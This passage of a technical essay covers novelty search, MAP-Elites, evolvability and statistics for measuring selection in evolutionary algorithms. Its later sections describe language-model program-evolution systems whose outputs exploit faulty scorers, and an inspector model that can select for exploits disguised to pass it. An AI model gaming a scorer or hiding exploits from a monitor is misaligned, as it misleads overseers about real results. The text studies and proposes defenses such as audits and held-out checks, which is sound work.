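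Random subsets can eliminate specialists, because a candidate's special skill counts only when the relevant case is in use. At a 10% sampling rate, a given case has a 12% chance of being absent for 20 generations in a row, which is long enough for a specialist in it to disappear. Informed down-sampling reduces this risk by using the population's results to choose cases that differ from one another. In Geiger and colleagues' experiments, it gave the best median result on the largest real problem, which had 124 input variables, but the worst on the small synthetic one.

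## Rewarding new behaviour and keeping an archive of it

Fitness sharing and lexicase selection still reward candidates for doing the task. Novelty search removes that reward and selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) recommends it for deceptive problems, where the steps that raise the score lead away from the solution. Its example is a Chinese finger trap, which tightens if you pull your fingers apart and loosens if you push them together.

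To measure difference, the designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it might be the position where the robot stopped. A candidate's novelty is its mean distance to the *k* nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones:

**novelty = (1/*k*) × sum of the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours**

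The algorithm then selects for novelty as it would for any other score. In the original version, a candidate enters the archive permanently if its novelty exceeds a threshold.

Suppose robots move along a line, *k* is 2, and earlier robots stopped at 0, 1, 2 and 10. A robot that stops at 6 is 4 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 4. One that stops at 1.5 has a novelty of 0.5. If the robot at 6 enters the archive, the next one to stop there has a novelty of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If that robot enters too, a third robot stopping there has a novelty of 0. The reward for any single behaviour falls to zero as copies of it enter the archive, so the population has to keep finding new behaviours.

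### A maze with dead ends

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. They compared three methods, all of which used NEAT with the same settings to evolve the robots' neural networks. One rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, novelty search rewarded them for stopping far from where other robots had stopped, and the third selected robots at random. In the hard maze, dead ends ran close to the goal, and a robot had to pass through areas further away to reach it. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

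| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze it worked every time, but it took about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search, and its networks had almost three times as many connections as those from novelty search. Novelty search also did better on a second task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as it could.

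The walls of the maze contributed to this success. While the maze was closed, a robot could reach new places only by learning to avoid walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could wander into a large empty area, where a slightly different heading was enough to reach a new place. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, which is not significantly different from the 2 of 100 solved by rewarding closeness to the goal.

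### Which differences count

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, warn that novelty search works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. The number of measurements in the descriptor does not reliably predict this problem. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position up to 200 times per run, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the closed hard maze without slowing significantly. They think NEAT helped by starting with small networks, which tend to produce simple behaviours first, but they did not repeat the test with networks of a fixed size.

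Novelty search still solved the maze with a coarser descriptor, a 4×4 grid that distinguished only 16 stopping places, but it took about three times as many evaluations. It did much worse when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, which is the information the ordinary fitness function uses, and succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor gives the same value to a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path if they are equally far from the goal, so it can hide progress along the right path.

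Candidates can also differ in trivial ways. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, point out that if the descriptor were the direction a robot faces at the end, a robot could produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, call a descriptor aligned if searching for new behaviour also tends to improve performance. Final position in a closed maze is aligned, because a robot that keeps reaching new places eventually reaches the goal. The number of legs on a walking robot does not fit this definition, because a robot with an unusual number of legs may still walk badly. Designers who want walkers with different numbers of legs therefore need a method that rewards quality as well as difference.

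### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different behaviours and the best available candidate for each. The best-known one is MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a fitness function and a behaviour descriptor, then divides the range of each descriptor measurement into intervals. This produces a grid of cells, each of which can hold one candidate, called an elite. After placing some random candidates in the grid, the algorithm repeats these steps:

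1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its elite.
2. Run the copy, recording its score and its behaviour.
3. Find the cell that matches this behaviour.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current elite. Otherwise discard it.

The grid below holds walking robots. Height and weight are the descriptor, and the numbers are speeds.

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
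|---|---|---|---|
| **Tall** | empty | 4 | empty |
| **Medium height** | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| **Short** | 6 | empty | 2 |

The algorithm keeps a tall, light robot with a speed of 3 because its cell is empty. A short, heavy robot with a speed of 5 replaces the one in its cell, which has a speed of 2. But the algorithm discards a robot of medium height and weight with a speed of 8, although it is faster than all but one robot in the grid, because that one is already in its cell.

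Researchers commonly summarise such a grid by its coverage, which is the share of cells that contain a candidate, and its QD-score, which is the sum of all the elites' scores. In the example, the first two additions raise coverage from 6/9 to 7/9 and the QD-score from 33 to 39.

The QD-score depends on where the scoring scale starts. The slow robot in the empty cell adds 3, as much as the improvement from 2 to 5. If the designer added 100 to every score, filling the empty cell would add 103 and the improvement would still add 3, so the QD-score would mostly measure coverage. The algorithm would behave as before, because it only compares scores within a cell.

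MAP-Elites can also find a better overall winner than a search that looks only for the single best candidate. A mediocre candidate in one cell may produce an offspring that becomes the best in another, which gives the search more ways around dead ends. Mouret and Clune, whose own results were preliminary, cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search for each cell did.

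Some systems that evolve programs with language models use the same idea. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, AlphaEvolve's database combines MAP-Elites with islands. Islands are separate populations that search independently and occasionally exchange their highest-scoring programs. OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation, also uses islands, five by default. Vesper, a 2026 system, uses islands without MAP-Elites.

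Islands can preserve two different approaches without a behaviour descriptor, because the approaches arose in different populations. But the highest-scoring programs are the ones that move between islands, so an exploit with an inflated score should be among the first to spread.

### Lucky entries and false ones

An archive of elites is especially vulnerable to the winner's curse because every cell has its own winner. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates a cell has received, so behaviours that are easy to reach look better than rare ones of the same quality. If each of 1,000 cells has received 100 equally good candidates, the QD-score is too high by about 2,510 standard deviations of the noise on average.

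In the basic version of MAP-Elites, a lucky entry also keeps its score until another candidate beats it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an elite with a true quality of 10 has a stored score of 12.5. A challenger with a true quality of 11 has a 7% chance of replacing it. If the algorithm evaluated both afresh, the challenger would win 76% of the time.

Noise can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. In an extreme case, a robot might behave so erratically that each run is equally likely to land in any of 100 cells. Evaluating 100 copies of it would fill about 63 cells on average, whereas 100 copies of a robot that always behaved the same way would fill one. Judged by coverage, the erratic robot's archive would look varied, but it would contain a single genotype.

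A designer can reduce both errors by evaluating every candidate several times and using its average score and behaviour, but this takes a lot of computation. Retesting only the candidates that are about to enter the archive takes less. If 5% of offspring get that far and each is evaluated nine more times, this adds an average of 0.45 evaluations per offspring instead of nine. The algorithm should then ignore the first score, because it may have been high only by luck. Averaging nine evaluations cuts the noise to a third, so even after retesting 100 equally good candidates, a cell's stored score would be too high by only about 0.84 standard deviations of the original noise.

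Retesting entrants doesn't remove lucky elites that are already in the archive, so the algorithm has to re-evaluate stored candidates from time to time and move or replace them where necessary. Keeping several candidates in each cell also helps, because one lucky candidate then doesn't displace all the alternatives. At the end of a run, the designer can re-evaluate the whole archive and recalculate coverage and the QD-score from the new results. This makes the reported figures more accurate but cannot recover good candidates that lost to lucky ones.

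Repeated evaluation does not remove exploits of a faulty scorer. Dharna and colleagues describe two archives that filled with worthless entries, one because a trained model scored them wrongly and the other because a language model put them in the wrong cells.

A grid limits the damage from an exploit in one respect. Under fitness-proportional selection, a candidate with a hugely inflated score gets a huge number of offspring. In MAP-Elites, every elite has the same chance of becoming a parent, so an exploit gains influence only by spreading to more cells. Genuine solutions survive in cells it doesn't reach, but it shuts out every genuine candidate with a lower score from the cells it occupies. Correcting the scorer later will not help unless the designer also rescores the archive.

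### Lineages with varied offspring

Because MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from the filled cells, a lineage that holds 30 of 40 filled cells supplies 75% of the parents, whatever its scores. This favours lineages whose offspring behave in many different ways. Researchers call the ability to produce varied offspring "evolvability", although some definitions also require the variation to be useful.

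Novelty search should favour evolvability for a similar reason. Suppose half of one lineage's offspring behave in new enough ways to survive, compared with a tenth of another's. If the two lineages start in equal numbers and every candidate has the same number of offspring, the first will outnumber the second by 5 to 1 after one generation and 25 to 1 after two. This is nearly the opposite of selection for mutational robustness, which favours lineages whose offspring resemble their parents.

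In *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) found that novelty search produced more evolvable candidates than ordinary selection in a maze. In a walking task it produced better walkers, but they were no more evolvable. Walking requires delicate balance, so mutations easily spoil it. When Lehman and Stanley let genotypes influence their own reproduction, evolvability in such fragile tasks rose under novelty search but fell under ordinary selection.

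It was less clear why evolvability should stay high once a population has reached every place it can. Doncieux and colleagues studied this in a maze and with a simulated arm that pushed a ball around a square arena. They divided each space into 2,500 cells and measured a candidate's evolvability by making 5,000 mutated copies and counting how many cells the copies reached. They also measured how evenly the copies spread across the cells.

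Under novelty search, evolvability rose and stayed high throughout runs of 1,000 generations. It was lower when the algorithm selected candidates at random or for closeness to a goal. In another version, which rewarded candidates for going beyond the outer limits of the area already explored, evolvability tended to fall once candidates reached the edge, because those with less varied offspring were better at staying there.

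Doncieux and colleagues suspected that the changing archive kept evolvability high. As candidates gather in one area, its novelty falls and other areas become attractive again, so lineages that can move quickly have an advantage. To test this, they ran novelty search for a while and then replaced the population with random candidates. Evolvability soon recovered if the archive and population used to calculate novelty kept changing, but it stayed low if the researchers froze them.

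Evolvability therefore meets one criterion for an implicit objective, because it does not rise when the experimenter removes the supposed cause. The experiment did not test whether evolvability would spread even if it lowered a candidate's novelty.

Some earlier studies found less evolvability under novelty search than under ordinary selection. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that candidates in those tasks were too fragile to move from one new behaviour to another, or that populations were too small, with only 25 candidates in one maze study. They did not test either explanation.

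### Selection or drift?

The advantage of varied offspring looks like selection, but evolvability can also appear to rise by drift alone. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) simulated 40,000 organisms on a grid, where each square was a niche. An organism's evolvability was its chance of moving to a neighbouring square when it reproduced. All the organisms started in the centre with the same evolvability, which occasionally rose or fell slightly, and none had a reproductive advantage.

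After 3,000 generations, the organisms' average evolvability had not changed significantly, but it had risen when the researchers averaged within each niche and then across niches. This was because the more evolvable organisms had travelled further and so occupied more niches. For example, if 98 organisms with an evolvability of 0.05 share one niche and two organisms with 0.10 have a niche each, the average is 0.051 across organisms and 0.083 across niches. Anyone who sampled one organism from each niche would overestimate the population's average evolvability.

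In a second model, each organism had two offspring and each niche could hold only five organisms. Average evolvability rose across the whole population, although survival within a niche was still random. It also rose among simulated robots whose niches were the places where they stopped in a maze. When NEAT evolved the robots' networks, evolvability rose significantly more than in a control that assigned robots to niches at random.

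Lehman and Stanley call this a non-adaptive explanation, because no organism is better at competing within a niche. But evolvable organisms do leave more descendants. Suppose that half of the offspring that stay in a crowded niche find room, while all those that move reach an empty one. An organism whose offspring each move with probability *p* then has an expected number of surviving offspring of

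2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) × ½ = 1 + *p*

An organism with an evolvability of 0.10 therefore leaves about 5% more surviving offspring than one with 0.05. In terms of the Price equation, evolvability and reproductive success covary positively, so this is an implicit selection pressure rather than drift. This pressure lasts only while some niches are empty, because moving gives no advantage once they are all full. That is why the changing archive matters in Doncieux and colleagues' explanation.

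Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "selection". Wilder and Stanley (2015), in *Reconciling Explanations for the Evolution of Evolvability*, accept that any form of selection is adaptive in a general sense, but they distinguish selection towards a target from selection for being different. They also distinguish the evolvability of individuals from that of populations. If each of ten candidates can produce seven new behaviours by mutation, the population can produce seven in total if the sets are identical and 70 if they don't overlap.

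Wilder and Stanley compared several forms of selection in a model of genes that switch one another on and off. Each population had 100 individuals with ten genes each. Selection for rare patterns of gene activity produced the most evolvable individuals and the most evolvable populations. Selection towards a target that kept changing produced the next most evolvable individuals, but these populations were no more evolvable than those that evolved by drift. Their members had become genetically similar, so they could reach many of the same new patterns. Selection towards a fixed target produced the least evolvable populations.

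Drift can thus preserve variety that selection towards a target removes, but selection for difference did better than drift by both measures. A designer who wants evolvability can also select for it directly. Mengistu, Lehman and Clune did this in *Evolvability Search* by rewarding candidates for varied offspring. This produced higher evolvability than novelty search in two robot tasks, but the algorithm has to create and test many offspring of each candidate to calculate its score.

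### Is the descriptor an objective?

Lehman and Stanley argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that novelty search is "immune to the problems of deception and local optima" because it ignores the objective. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more broadly that the more ambitious a goal is, the less information an ordinary score gives about how to reach it. If so, designers could avoid misdirected optimisation by searching without an objective.

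Novelty search still maximises a number that the designer defined. Lehman and Stanley say that the designer must fit the measure of novelty to the task. In the maze, they measured novelty by final position, which suits the task of reaching a certain place. Measuring it by final direction would have rewarded turning on the spot. Quality-diversity algorithms involve a similar choice. Pugh and colleagues say that these algorithms treat all parts of the behaviour space as equally important, so the designer's choice of descriptor determines how much effort goes into each kind of behaviour.

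Frans and colleagues note that most quality-diversity algorithms need a descriptor specified by hand, though some newer methods construct one automatically. The designer then doesn't have to choose the measurements, but the descriptor may still capture differences irrelevant to the task.

Very similar genotypes may also produce a varied set of behaviours. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the elites in different cells probably occupy a small part of the search space, because good solutions have much in common. This can speed up the search, since parts of one elite may be useful in another. But it means a full grid is not evidence that the algorithm has explored widely different designs.

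Novelty search does have an objective, as the reply says, but that objective differs from a fixed target. Under ordinary selection, a dead end close to the goal keeps its high score however many robots are already there, whereas under novelty search its value falls as robots visit it. This protects the search from getting stuck on any one behaviour, including a single exploit, but not from an endless supply of easily produced differences, such as slightly different headings in the empty area outside the maze. Going back to the original fitness function did not solve the problem there either.

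## Measuring and controlling unintended selection

The remedy for an unwanted trait depends on what makes it spread. Programs may grow because mutation tends to lengthen them or because the fitness function scores long ones too highly, and fixing one of these will not stop growth caused by the other. The cause is easier to find in an evolutionary algorithm than in nature, because the computer can record every score, parent and offspring.

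### Estimating the three parts

The Price equation splits a change in a trait into score, residual and transmission parts. To estimate these parts, a designer needs a log of every candidate's trait value, score and offspring, including candidates that had no offspring.

The four programs in the earlier example have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and scores 1, 2, 2 and 3, and they leave 0, 0, 2 and 2 offspring. The covariance of size with offspring is 10. The score accounts for 7.5 of this, and the other 2.5 is unrelated to the score. If every child is 3 units longer than its parent, transmission adds 3. The mean size therefore rises by 7.5 + 2.5 + 3 = 13 units, from 25 to 38.

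A single generation cannot show whether the residual part, 2.5, reflects a preference for length. It comes entirely from the two programs that scored 2, because the longer one took both of their places. If each place were filled independently and was equally likely to go to either program, the longer one would take both a quarter of the time, so chance alone would produce 2.5 that often. The shorter one would also take both a quarter of the time, giving −2.5, and otherwise they would take one each, giving 0.

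Averaging over many generations shrinks the effect of luck but not that of a real preference. In this example, luck alone gives the residual part a standard deviation of about 1.8 per generation, so its average over 50 such generations would have a standard error of about 0.25. An average of 0.5 or more would be hard to explain by luck. In a real run the population changes, so the designer has to estimate the effect of luck separately for each generation. One way is to randomly shuffle offspring counts among candidates with equal scores, recalculate the residual part, and repeat this a thousand times.

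Even with perfect data, the score part cannot show whether length itself helped programs to score.

### Selection gradients

Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for this problem in 1983, and biologists still use it. It fits relative reproductive success to several traits at once:

***w* = 1 + β₁(*z*₁ − mean of *z*₁) + β₂(*z*₂ − mean of *z*₂) + … + error**

Each β is a selection gradient. It estimates how much reproductive success changes with one trait when the other measured traits stay the same. The plain covariance of a trait with reproductive success, which biologists call the selection differential, also includes selection on anything that goes along with the trait. With two traits:

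differential of trait 1 = β₁ Var(*z*₁) + β₂ Cov(*z*₁, *z*₂)

Suppose the two longer programs each contain one loop and the shorter ones contain none. The number of offspring is then exactly twice the number of loops, so the gradient is 2 for loops and 0 for size. The covariance of size and loops is 5, so size's whole differential of 10 (2 × 5) comes from its association with loops. In Sober's terms, there was selection of long programs but selection for loops. The method can only separate traits that somebody measured. If nobody had counted the loops, the gradient for size would have been 10/125, or 0.08 offspring per unit, and length would have looked like the target.

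It also needs many more candidates than traits. Fitting the four offspring counts to size and score together gives a perfect fit, with 0.2 more offspring per unit of size and 2 fewer per point of score. With three numbers fitted to only four programs, this result is almost meaningless, even though it appears to show selection against high scores.

Roberts and colleagues (2014), in *Testing biological hypotheses with embodied robots*, measured gradients in swimming robots modelled on early fish. The number of vertebrae in the tail, the span of the tail fin and the distance at which a robot noticed a predator could all evolve. The fitness function combined five measures of feeding and fleeing and never changed, but the forces acting on the vertebrae did:

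- In the first generation, direct selection increased their number.
- In the second, the gradient was close to zero. The number rose through chance and through a correlation with detection distance.
- In the third, the differential was zero although the gradient was strongly positive, because direct and indirect selection cancelled out.

Each generation had only six genotypes, and just three of the ten gradients for vertebrae were significant even at the 10% level. Roberts and colleagues reply that they measured the whole population and so did not need to allow for sampling error. Their reply is fair as an account of which robots reproduced in this run, but it does not show that the same forces would appear in another run.

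A much larger study, *Morphological Evolution*, applied the method to 540,000 simulated robots scored on how far they moved. Four body traits, including the numbers of segments and branches, explained about 20% of the variation in score, and eight sensor and wiring traits explained about 24%. The traits that mattered differed between populations and between generations. Much of the unexplained variation may come from unmeasured traits, or from combinations of traits that a straight-line fit misses.

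Both robot studies fitted the score to the traits. This method shows which traits the fitness function rewards, but it cannot detect an advantage that bypasses the score. To look for an implicit selection pressure, a designer should fit the number of offspring instead and include the score among the predictors.

Gradients are also hard to compare. Ragusa (2023) argues in *Harnessing the Complexity of Natural Evolution to Enhance Evolutionary Algorithms* that a gradient's units depend on the trait and that biologists disagree about how to standardise gradients. The gradient of 0.08 per unit of size becomes 0.89 when multiplied by the standard deviation of size, and 2 when multiplied by the mean. Roberts and colleagues scaled by half of each trait's range, while *Morphological Evolution* used the mean.

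A selection gradient does not measure inheritance. Svensson (2023), reviewing forty years of selection-gradient studies, considers the ability to study selection and inheritance separately a strength of the method. However, a strong gradient may produce no lasting change, so a designer still needs to estimate transmission separately.

### Counting offspring

Evert Haasdijk and Jacqueline Heinerman measure selection pressure by the rank correlation between score and number of offspring. This is useful if the designer cannot determine the pressure from the algorithm's rules, such as when robots must meet to mate.

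One common rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, looks at every pair of candidates. A pair agrees if the candidate with the higher score also has more offspring, and disagrees if it has fewer:

tau-b = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs that differ in score × pairs that differ in offspring)

The four programs form six pairs. Score and number of offspring rank three pairs in the same order and none in opposite orders. Five pairs differ in score and four differ in offspring, so tau-b is 3/√20, or 0.67. Using size instead of score gives 4/√24, or 0.82. Size predicts reproduction better than score does, so a designer should look for a cause, although four programs are far too few to establish one.

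A rank correlation can miss selection that favours intermediate values. If the shortest and longest programs leave no offspring and those in between leave two each, tau-b between size and number of offspring is zero. A rank correlation can also miss mutational robustness, whose effect appears only among the grandchildren. A trait's influence on the number of offspring can also change during a run. In their experiment with puck-collecting robots, Haasdijk and colleagues found that neither distance travelled nor pucks collected had much influence on a robot's number of offspring at the start.

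Ragusa proposes a measure that ignores scores and traits altogether. If *N* candidates leave *N* offspring and every parent is drawn at random, a candidate has exactly *n* offspring with probability

C(*N*, *n*) × (1/*N*)ⁿ × (1 − 1/*N*)^(*N* − *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* places out of *N*. Ragusa's "selection impact" is the distance between this distribution and the one the population actually produced. In a simulated population of 10,000, it was about 0.003 while the population was stuck on a peak and rose to about 0.05 whenever a useful mutation was spreading.

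Ragusa acknowledges that the measure cannot connect selection to a particular trait. It is also sensitive to any departure from random drawing, including an unusually even distribution of offspring. If each of four candidates leaves exactly one offspring, nothing has been selected, yet the distance is 0.63. The distance is only 0.48 for the four programs in the example, where two parents have two offspring each. Random drawing would produce that pattern 14% of the time.

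### Control runs

Statistics from a single run can suggest what causes a trend, and a control run can test this by removing the suspected cause. The simplest control randomly reassigns the scores among the candidates after each evaluation and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Competition stays equally strong, but a candidate's score no longer depends on the candidate. Any trend that persists must have a cause other than the link between candidates and their scores. The random function used to reveal structural bias works on the same principle.

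Frans and colleagues used random scores as a baseline when they evolved bit strings. On their simplest task, the final strings had an average novelty of 3.1 under random scores, 7.6 under selection for novelty and 0.0 under selection by the real score. The baseline shows that selection by the real score removed diversity, since random scores left some.

A shuffle has to cover every step that uses the score, including deletion. In *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, Cantú-Paz calculated the selection intensity when an algorithm picks parents at random but always deletes the worst candidate. Selection intensity is the rise in mean score, in standard deviations, for each population's worth of births. With a population of 256 and one replacement at a time, this method has an intensity of 2.96, compared with 0.56 for tournaments of two with random deletion. An experimenter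 who randomised only the choice of parents would therefore leave most of the selection in place and might attribute its effects to mutation.

Shuffling also leaves in place any selection that does not use the score. When Fernández Pérez and colleagues let robots choose genotypes at random, the robots still improved at driving fast and straight without hitting obstacles, presumably because robots that drove well met more mates.

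Mark Bedau and colleagues' neutral shadow populations also remove this kind of selection. A shadow population has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths as the real run, but the candidates that reproduce and die are chosen at random. Comparing all three kinds of run can separate the causes. In a hypothetical case, programs start with an average length of 100.

| Run | What can still change the average | Average length after 50 generations |
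|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Score, other routes to reproduction, variation bias | 400 |
| Shuffled scores | Other routes to reproduction, variation bias | 180 |
| Neutral shadow | Variation bias | 150 |

If these are averages over many runs, so that drift cancels out, about 220 units of growth depend on the score, 30 on other routes to reproduction and 50 on variation bias. The split is only approximate because, as Okasha and Otsuka showed, the effects of selection and transmission are not necessarily additive.

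One shadow run is not enough to rule out chance. If the four programs' parents were drawn at random, the parents' average size would still reach 35 or more in 6% of generations. Roberts and colleagues ran their algorithm three times without selection, and some traits moved steadily in one direction for several generations, by as much as they had with selection.

Control populations can also become too different from the real population for a fair comparison. After many generations of shuffled scores, most programs no longer work, and a language model may lengthen broken code more than working code. The designer can reduce this problem by saving populations from the real run and starting a short control run from each.

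### Four levers

A designer who knows the cause can repair the scorer, restrict variation, weaken selection, or add a constraint or second objective. The table applies each change to the four programs, using tournaments of two. It assumes that the longest program deserves a score of 2 rather than the 3 it receives, and that mutation adds 3 units of length without affecting quality.

| Change | Growth from selection | Growth from mutation | Gain in intended quality |
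|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Repair the scorer | 5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Stop mutation from adding length | 7.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weaken selection (fitness-proportional) | 3.75 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Subtract 0.06 points per unit of size | 0 | 3 | 0.083 |

Repairing the scorer removes the undeserved advantage without slowing progress. Some growth remains because the shortest program really is the worst. The size penalty stops all growth caused by selection, but it reduces the gain in quality by two thirds because it also penalises useful code.

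Weakening selection halves both the growth from selection and the gain in quality, but it doesn't reduce the growth from mutation. The population therefore grows more for each unit of quality it gains. Weaker selection has a similar limitation when scores are noisy. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models each candidate's score as its inherited value plus random noise, and only the highest scorers reproduce. If both parts are normally distributed with the same spread, the top 1% are on average 1.9 standard deviations better than the population, and their scores overstate this lead by another 1.9. For the top 10%, both figures fall to 1.2. Weaker selection therefore reduces the overstatement, but it still makes up half of the apparent gain.

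Weaker selection helps more when it changes which type wins. For example, the erratic robot controllers described earlier took over only when selection was harsh. Weaker selection also lets genuine solutions survive longer before an exploit takes over, which may give a designer enough time to notice the exploit.

### Repairing and auditing the scorer

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tried three program-evolution systems on ten problems from computer systems research. They conclude that evolved solutions are only as strong as their evaluators, and recommend varied tests and thorough checks. They consider correctness easy to check in this field, for example by testing whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. Yet the three scorers that Oved and colleagues found accepting incomplete work came from the same group's benchmark, so even easy checks can be left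 out.

One of the three systems, ShinkaEvolve, breeds only from programs that pass a correctness check, while OpenEvolve does not require this. OpenEvolve found the best solution in 9 of 20 comparisons and ShinkaEvolve in 8. The check had no obvious effect on scores, but the two systems also choose parents differently, and a high score is not evidence that a solution is genuine.

Some problems have an upper bound on the score that can be proved before the run begins, and any score above it must come from an exploit or a fault. In one popular test problem, 26 circles must fit inside a square of side 1 without overlapping, and the score is the sum of their radii. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.88.

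An audit can correct the results of a search that has already finished. Oved and colleagues went through the programs in each run in order, rerunning a program only if its score would beat the best score that had passed a check of the program's output. This took about six reruns per run, compared with 200 for checking every program. The table shows how the audit changed the apparent advantage of evolution over programs that the language model wrote from scratch with the same number of tokens.

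| Task | Evolutionary method | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| Transaction scheduling | OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Transaction scheduling | EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Data broadcast | EvoX | 1.08 | 1.05 |

On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve had seemed to be far ahead and EvoX last, but after the audit EvoX was slightly ahead of the other two. Across all five tasks, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on a geometry problem, it won by 23% to 28%. With a different language model, the advantage on the three systems tasks was larger, averaging 30%, so evolution can still help even though the audit showed that the largest gain in the original results was false.

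The audit came too late to affect which programs bred, and it could not cover seven of the data-broadcast winners because they failed to run again. Oved and colleagues suggest storing a measure of how much of the task each program completed, which would have made the reruns unnecessary.

### Restricting what can change

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* contains some indirect evidence on restricting variation. It compares OpenEvolve, where a language model returns code in a single reply, with Vesper, where a coding agent can read files, edit them and run tests before submitting a program. Both used GPT-5.2-codex on the problem of packing 26 circles, with 40 million tokens per run.

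Without inspection, Vesper's runs produced scores above ten billion. OpenEvolve's highest score was 2.54, which is possible for a genuine packing, although it generated two to three times as many programs. OpenEvolve's narrower form of variation seems to have prevented the most blatant exploits. But Vesper's best valid score was 2.636, so the restriction may also have prevented good solutions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two systems differ in other ways and each setting had two runs.

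A designer can also allow only limited edits instead of full rewrites. Limited edits are easier to inspect and trace, but they tend to leave inert code in place that a rewrite could drop. A limit on length alone gives little protection against exploits. The mutation that ruined Poudel and colleagues' search removed a single step from a program, so almost any length limit would have allowed it. Enforcing the ban on changes to that part of the code would have stopped it. To compare limited edits with rewrites directly, one could apply both to the same parents and measure how much length each adds and how many offspring fail a strict check.

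### An inspector before reproduction

Vesper can also use a second agent as an inspector. After a program is scored, the inspector reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Flagged programs cannot become parents. The inspector was always GPT-5.1-codex-mini, a cheaper model. In some runs, the main agent could also search a database of earlier trials.

| Main model | Database | Programs without / with inspector | Flagged | Best valid score without / with inspector |
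|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 452 / 338 | 7.8% | 2.636 / 2.636 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 742 / 568 | 16.6% | 2.636 / 2.631 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 / 101 | 0% | 2.636 / 2.627 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 90 / 87 | 0% | 2.636 / 2.612 |

After the runs without an inspector, the researchers discarded scores above 3. They write that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but in their table, its best score with inspection is the same in one setting and lower in the other. Inspection used tokens that could have been used to generate more programs, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with it.

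The stronger model did surprisingly well without an inspector, given that nothing stopped its exploits from becoming parents. One possible reason is that selection in Vesper is fairly mild. Each of its five islands holds at most five programs, and 30% of parents come from the lower-scoring 80%, so genuine programs could keep producing offspring alongside an exploit.

The researchers conclude that more capable models exploit scorers more often, based on two models and two runs per setting. The inspector was also the same model as the weaker programmer, so it might have missed some of that model's exploits. But the weaker model's scores stayed below 3 even without inspection, which suggests that it produced few exploits, or at least no blatant ones.

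### Selection for passing the inspector

An inspector changes which programs reproduce, so it adds a selection pressure. Suppose it lets through 10% of programs with an obvious exploit and 60% of those with a disguised one, and that the two kinds otherwise reproduce equally well. Each round of inspection then multiplies the ratio of disguised to obvious exploits by six. If 1% of exploits are disguised at the start, 69% of the surviving exploits are disguised after three rounds.

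Inspection also selects among genuine programs, and it can favour conventional code even though nobody asked for it. If the inspector passed 95% of conventional programs but only 80% of equally good unusual ones, conventional programs would outnumber unusual ones by 31 to 1 after 20 generations, starting from equal numbers. These figures are hypothetical, and the Vesper runs are too few to show whether either effect occurred.

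The variation step can add to the pressure. If the system tells the language model why the inspector rejected its last program, the model can avoid whatever the inspector noticed, either by removing the exploit or by hiding it.

### Held-out checks

To detect such effects, a designer needs a second check that never influences the search. The algorithm records the check's result for every program but keeps it out of the scores, the choice of parents and the language model's prompts. If programs keep passing the inspector while a growing share fail the hidden check, the search is getting better at satisfying the inspector rather than at the task.

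The Price equation can show this within a single generation. Each program is given a trait value of 1 if it fails the hidden check and 0 if it passes. Suppose 10 of 100 programs fail and leave two offspring each, while the other 90 leave 80 in total. The covariance of failure with reproductive success is then 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the failing programs' share of parental places has doubled from 10% to 20%. To test whether the inspector is responsible, the designer can restart the search from the same saved population without the inspector. If disguised exploits no longer gain on obvious ones, the inspector was favouring the disguise.

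The hidden check has to test something the first check doesn't. In the data-broadcast task, one exploit supplied false prices for sending data, which the simulator used to calculate the cost. Its plans delivered all the data, so they passed the completeness test, and rerunning the program gave the same false cost. Oved and colleagues caught it only by comparing the program's network with the one in the task. A second inspector built on the same language model as the first could miss the same exploits.

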